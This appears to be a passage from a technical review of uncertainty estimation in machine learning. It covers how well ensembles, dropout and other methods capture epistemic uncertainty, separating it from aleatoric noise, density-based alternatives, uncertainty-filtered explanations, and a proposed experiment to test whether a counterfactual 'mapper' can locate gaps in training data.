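If all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, perhaps because they share an architecture and a gap in their training data, they agree with each other and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, propose a definition that includes such mistakes. For a model that predicts a quantity and a loss equal to the squared error, the epistemic uncertainty at x is

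$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_F\bigl[F(x)\bigr]}_{\text{spread of plausible truths}}+\underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_F[F(x)]-\hat a(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

Here F is drawn from all the true relationships that remain plausible given the data, and â is the model's prediction. Suppose the true value at x is equally likely to be 10 or 14, so its mean is 12 and its variance is 4. If an ensemble's predictions have a mean of 18 and a variance of 1, the ensemble estimates its epistemic uncertainty as 1. The definition gives 4 + (18 − 12)² = 40, of which 36 comes from the deployment gap.

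Nobody knows the plausible truths for real data, so Wizgall and colleagues built datasets where they could calculate them. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated new outcomes from known distributions over functions, with known noise. They varied the type of function, the noise and the coverage of the training data to create 312 tasks, then tested 17 methods on them.

The rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 for the worst method to 0.69 for the best. For aleatoric uncertainty, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible truths more closely than it followed the full quantity, so they all tended to miss the deployment gap. All the tasks were regression problems, so results for classifiers could differ.

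### Do the estimates rise where data are missing?

Some approximations stay confident inside a gap in the data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) examines two common approximations, including Monte Carlo dropout, in networks with one hidden layer. It proves that they can't always become much more uncertain between two separate regions where they are confident. If a bank has lent to people under 23 and over 35 but to nobody in between, its model might be confident about a 28-year-old. A mapper would then treat that prediction as certain and never reveal the gap. Other approximations can fail similarly, as the two-moons example showed.

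Wizgall and colleagues also tested a real gap in the training data. They trained each method on white wines only and checked whether its epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines than for white wines left out of training. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen red wine has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen white one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, they chose red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a wine is from the average training wine, allowing for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features.

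| Score | All red wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On the full set, simple distances, which require no trained model, did slightly better than any method's epistemic uncertainty. After matching, the ensemble did best among the methods trained without red wines, but it was still far behind a classifier trained on both colours. The red wines were therefore still easy to recognise from their features, but the uncertainty estimates did not reflect most of the difference. SNGP-Het, a network with an output layer designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, was one of the two best methods on the 312 tasks, but its uncertainty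 hardly rose on the matched red wines.

These results suggest that a mapper would start with a poor selection of inputs if the missing group resembled the training data in most respects. If only slightly more than half of the group's members have higher uncertainty than ordinary inputs, a threshold will classify most of the group as certain.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be hard to distinguish from training data because a network gives them nearly the same internal values as unrelated training examples, which Wizgall and colleagues describe as a collapse of features. Spectral normalisation, a constraint that helps the network preserve distances between inputs, raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that use a single network. It made no difference for ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement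 between predictions.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Sorting by epistemic uncertainty is useful only if the estimate responds to missing data and not to noise. Several papers doubt that it does, because estimates of epistemic uncertainty tend to rise and fall with estimates of noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two for one of its models. *Position* (2025), which argues that language-model agents need a new approach to uncertainty, cites a nearly perfect correlation in an ensemble trained on the ImageNet photo dataset. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be separated exactly.

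De Jong and colleagues object that a correlation between the estimates proves little. If the inputs with the noisiest labels are also the least familiar, accurate estimates of noise and unfamiliarity will be correlated. This happens in Wizgall and colleagues' tasks, where the true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of plausible truths had an average correlation of 0.42.

A better test changes only one kind of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues retrained models on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. They then shuffled 0% to 100% of the labels, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. They used two image datasets, a wine dataset and brain recordings, with four ways of approximating a Bayesian network.

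None of the methods passed completely, but the entropy formula did fairly well on epistemic uncertainty, which is what matters here. With an ensemble of ten networks, the epistemic estimate fell as the data grew, correlating above 0.95 with the expected change, and it responded only slightly to shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate was worse, because it rose as the dataset grew although the noise in the data had not changed. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave epistemic estimates that passed both tests, so the correlation that *Position* cites need not rule out a search for sparse data.

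Pretraining may make the epistemic estimate a less reliable guide to sparse data. De Jong and colleagues found that finetuned models behaved differently from models trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which discusses their work, gives the strength of the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty as 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. A mapper based on the pretrained model's estimate would probably lead the user to noisy labels rather than sparse data.

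*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) discusses a recent proof that no function of a model's predicted probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. It tries to avoid this limit by training separate parts of the network to estimate each kind. In one setting, the two estimates were only weakly correlated (0.168), but the epistemic estimate had almost no correlation with the model's errors (0.012). Separating the estimates therefore doesn't guarantee that either is useful.

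### Can density estimates replace them?

If uncertainty is unreliable, one could look for sparse data with a generative model, which estimates an input's probability density, but this can fail badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models, including VAEs and normalising flows, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher density to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

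A VAE's latent space has a related problem, because training pulls the codes towards a bell curve but the codes of real digits form clusters with gaps between them. Antorán and colleagues found that codes drawn from these gaps produced poor digits that made the classifier uncertain, even though many of those codes are typical under the bell curve. The bell curve's density at a code is therefore a poor guide to whether the training data include similar inputs. Distances to real training examples avoid this error, and they worked well on the wine data until the experimenters matched the wines for distance.

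### Using uncertainty to filter explanations

Two studies from 2025 use uncertainty more modestly, to decide whether to show an explanation at all. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* withholds the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, and otherwise uses aleatoric uncertainty to choose the type of explanation. It gives a counterfactual where classes overlap, because an example of another class should be nearby, and feature-importance scores elsewhere, because they should be more stable under small changes to the input.

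*Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) filters the counterfactuals for a model that predicts a property of a molecule. It lists every chemically valid molecule within a few edits of the original and keeps the ten whose predicted values differ most from the original's. This selection also favours molecules on which the model is badly wrong, so some of the counterfactuals reflect the model's errors rather than chemistry.

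They call a counterfactual truthful if the range of error around its true value doesn't overlap with the range around the original's. Suppose the original's true value is 2 and the model predicts 2.2. The error is 0.2, so the range runs from 1.8 to 2.2. If the model predicts 5 for a counterfactual whose true value is 4, the range is 3 to 5, and the counterfactual is truthful. If the true value is instead 2.5, the error is 2.5 and the range is 0 to 5, which overlaps with the original's, so the counterfactual is not truthful.

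The true value of a new molecule is usually unknown, so Teufel and colleagues discard the counterfactuals with the highest uncertainty and hope that these have the largest errors. The best uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble in which each network also predicts its own error variance. Filtering with these estimates substantially reduced the average and maximum errors on unfamiliar molecules and raised the share of truthful counterfactuals. They could measure truthfulness only on a few tasks where they could compute the true value.

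The same filter would be less useful for a mapper. It would catch inputs that remain uncertain after the shift, but it would miss counterfactuals on which the model is confident and wrong, because it relies on the same uncertainty estimate that made them look successful. A separately trained ensemble would be a better filter, but it could still miss mistakes caused by gaps in the training data, since both sets of networks would have learned from the same data.

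### A decisive test

Testing the claim about sparse data requires an experiment in which the researchers know what data is missing. No such study appears to have been published. The wine experiment withheld a known group, but it tested only whether methods could detect the group, not whether an explanation could identify what set it apart. The following design would test the mapper directly.

1. Take a dataset with a recorded group, such as borrowers under 25, and remove none, half, 90% or all of that group from the training data.
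2. Train the classifier on what remains. Train one VAE on the same data and another on the full set of inputs without labels, to see how much the first VAE erases.
3. Set aside a separate collection of inputs that includes the group. Sort it by epistemic uncertainty and train a mapper from its uncertain inputs to its certain ones.
4. Rank the features by how much the mapper changes them, relative to their normal spread, and record whether the feature that defines the missing group comes first.
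5. Repeat this for many groups, features and datasets.

The runs with nothing removed are controls. If the mapper ranks age first even when the training data include plenty of young borrowers, that ranking is not evidence of a gap in the data. A second control would keep every record of a group but shuffle its labels. A mapper meant to detect sparse data should not flag that group, because its labels are noisy but none of its records are missing.

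The mapper also needs strong competition:

- **A distance or density estimate.** One can replace each feature of an unfamiliar input with a typical value and see which replacement brings the input closest to the training data.
- **Error rates by group.** These need labels, but they also catch confident errors.
- **A classifier that separates the training data from the new inputs.** Its most important features show how the two sets differ. The classifier in the wine experiment suggests that this could work even where distances fail.
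- **Sensitivity analysis.** The derivatives that Depeweg and colleagues used on the gas-turbine data have already found gaps of this kind.
- **CLUE.** Comparing it with the mapper would show how much the shared shift loses.

A mapper can name the right feature by luck, with a 10% chance if there are ten features, so the number of trials matters. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 withheld groups per method, or fewer if both methods are tested on the same groups. This is practical for tabular data, where classifiers train quickly. The datasets of Wizgall and colleagues would be a good starting point, because they include two levels of data coverage and the true uncertainty of every input. Their outcomes are quantities rather than classes, so the experimenters would have to group inputs by ranges of the predicted value.

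For images, people would have to identify the missing feature from the mapper's output. A study could start with the crossed 7s. One group of participants would see only the uncertain digits, a second would see them with their plain VAE reconstructions, and a third would see them with the mapper's counterfactuals. All three groups would then say what they think is missing from the training data. If the third group did no better than the second, any benefit would come from the VAE, and an auditor looking for sparse data could skip the mapper.
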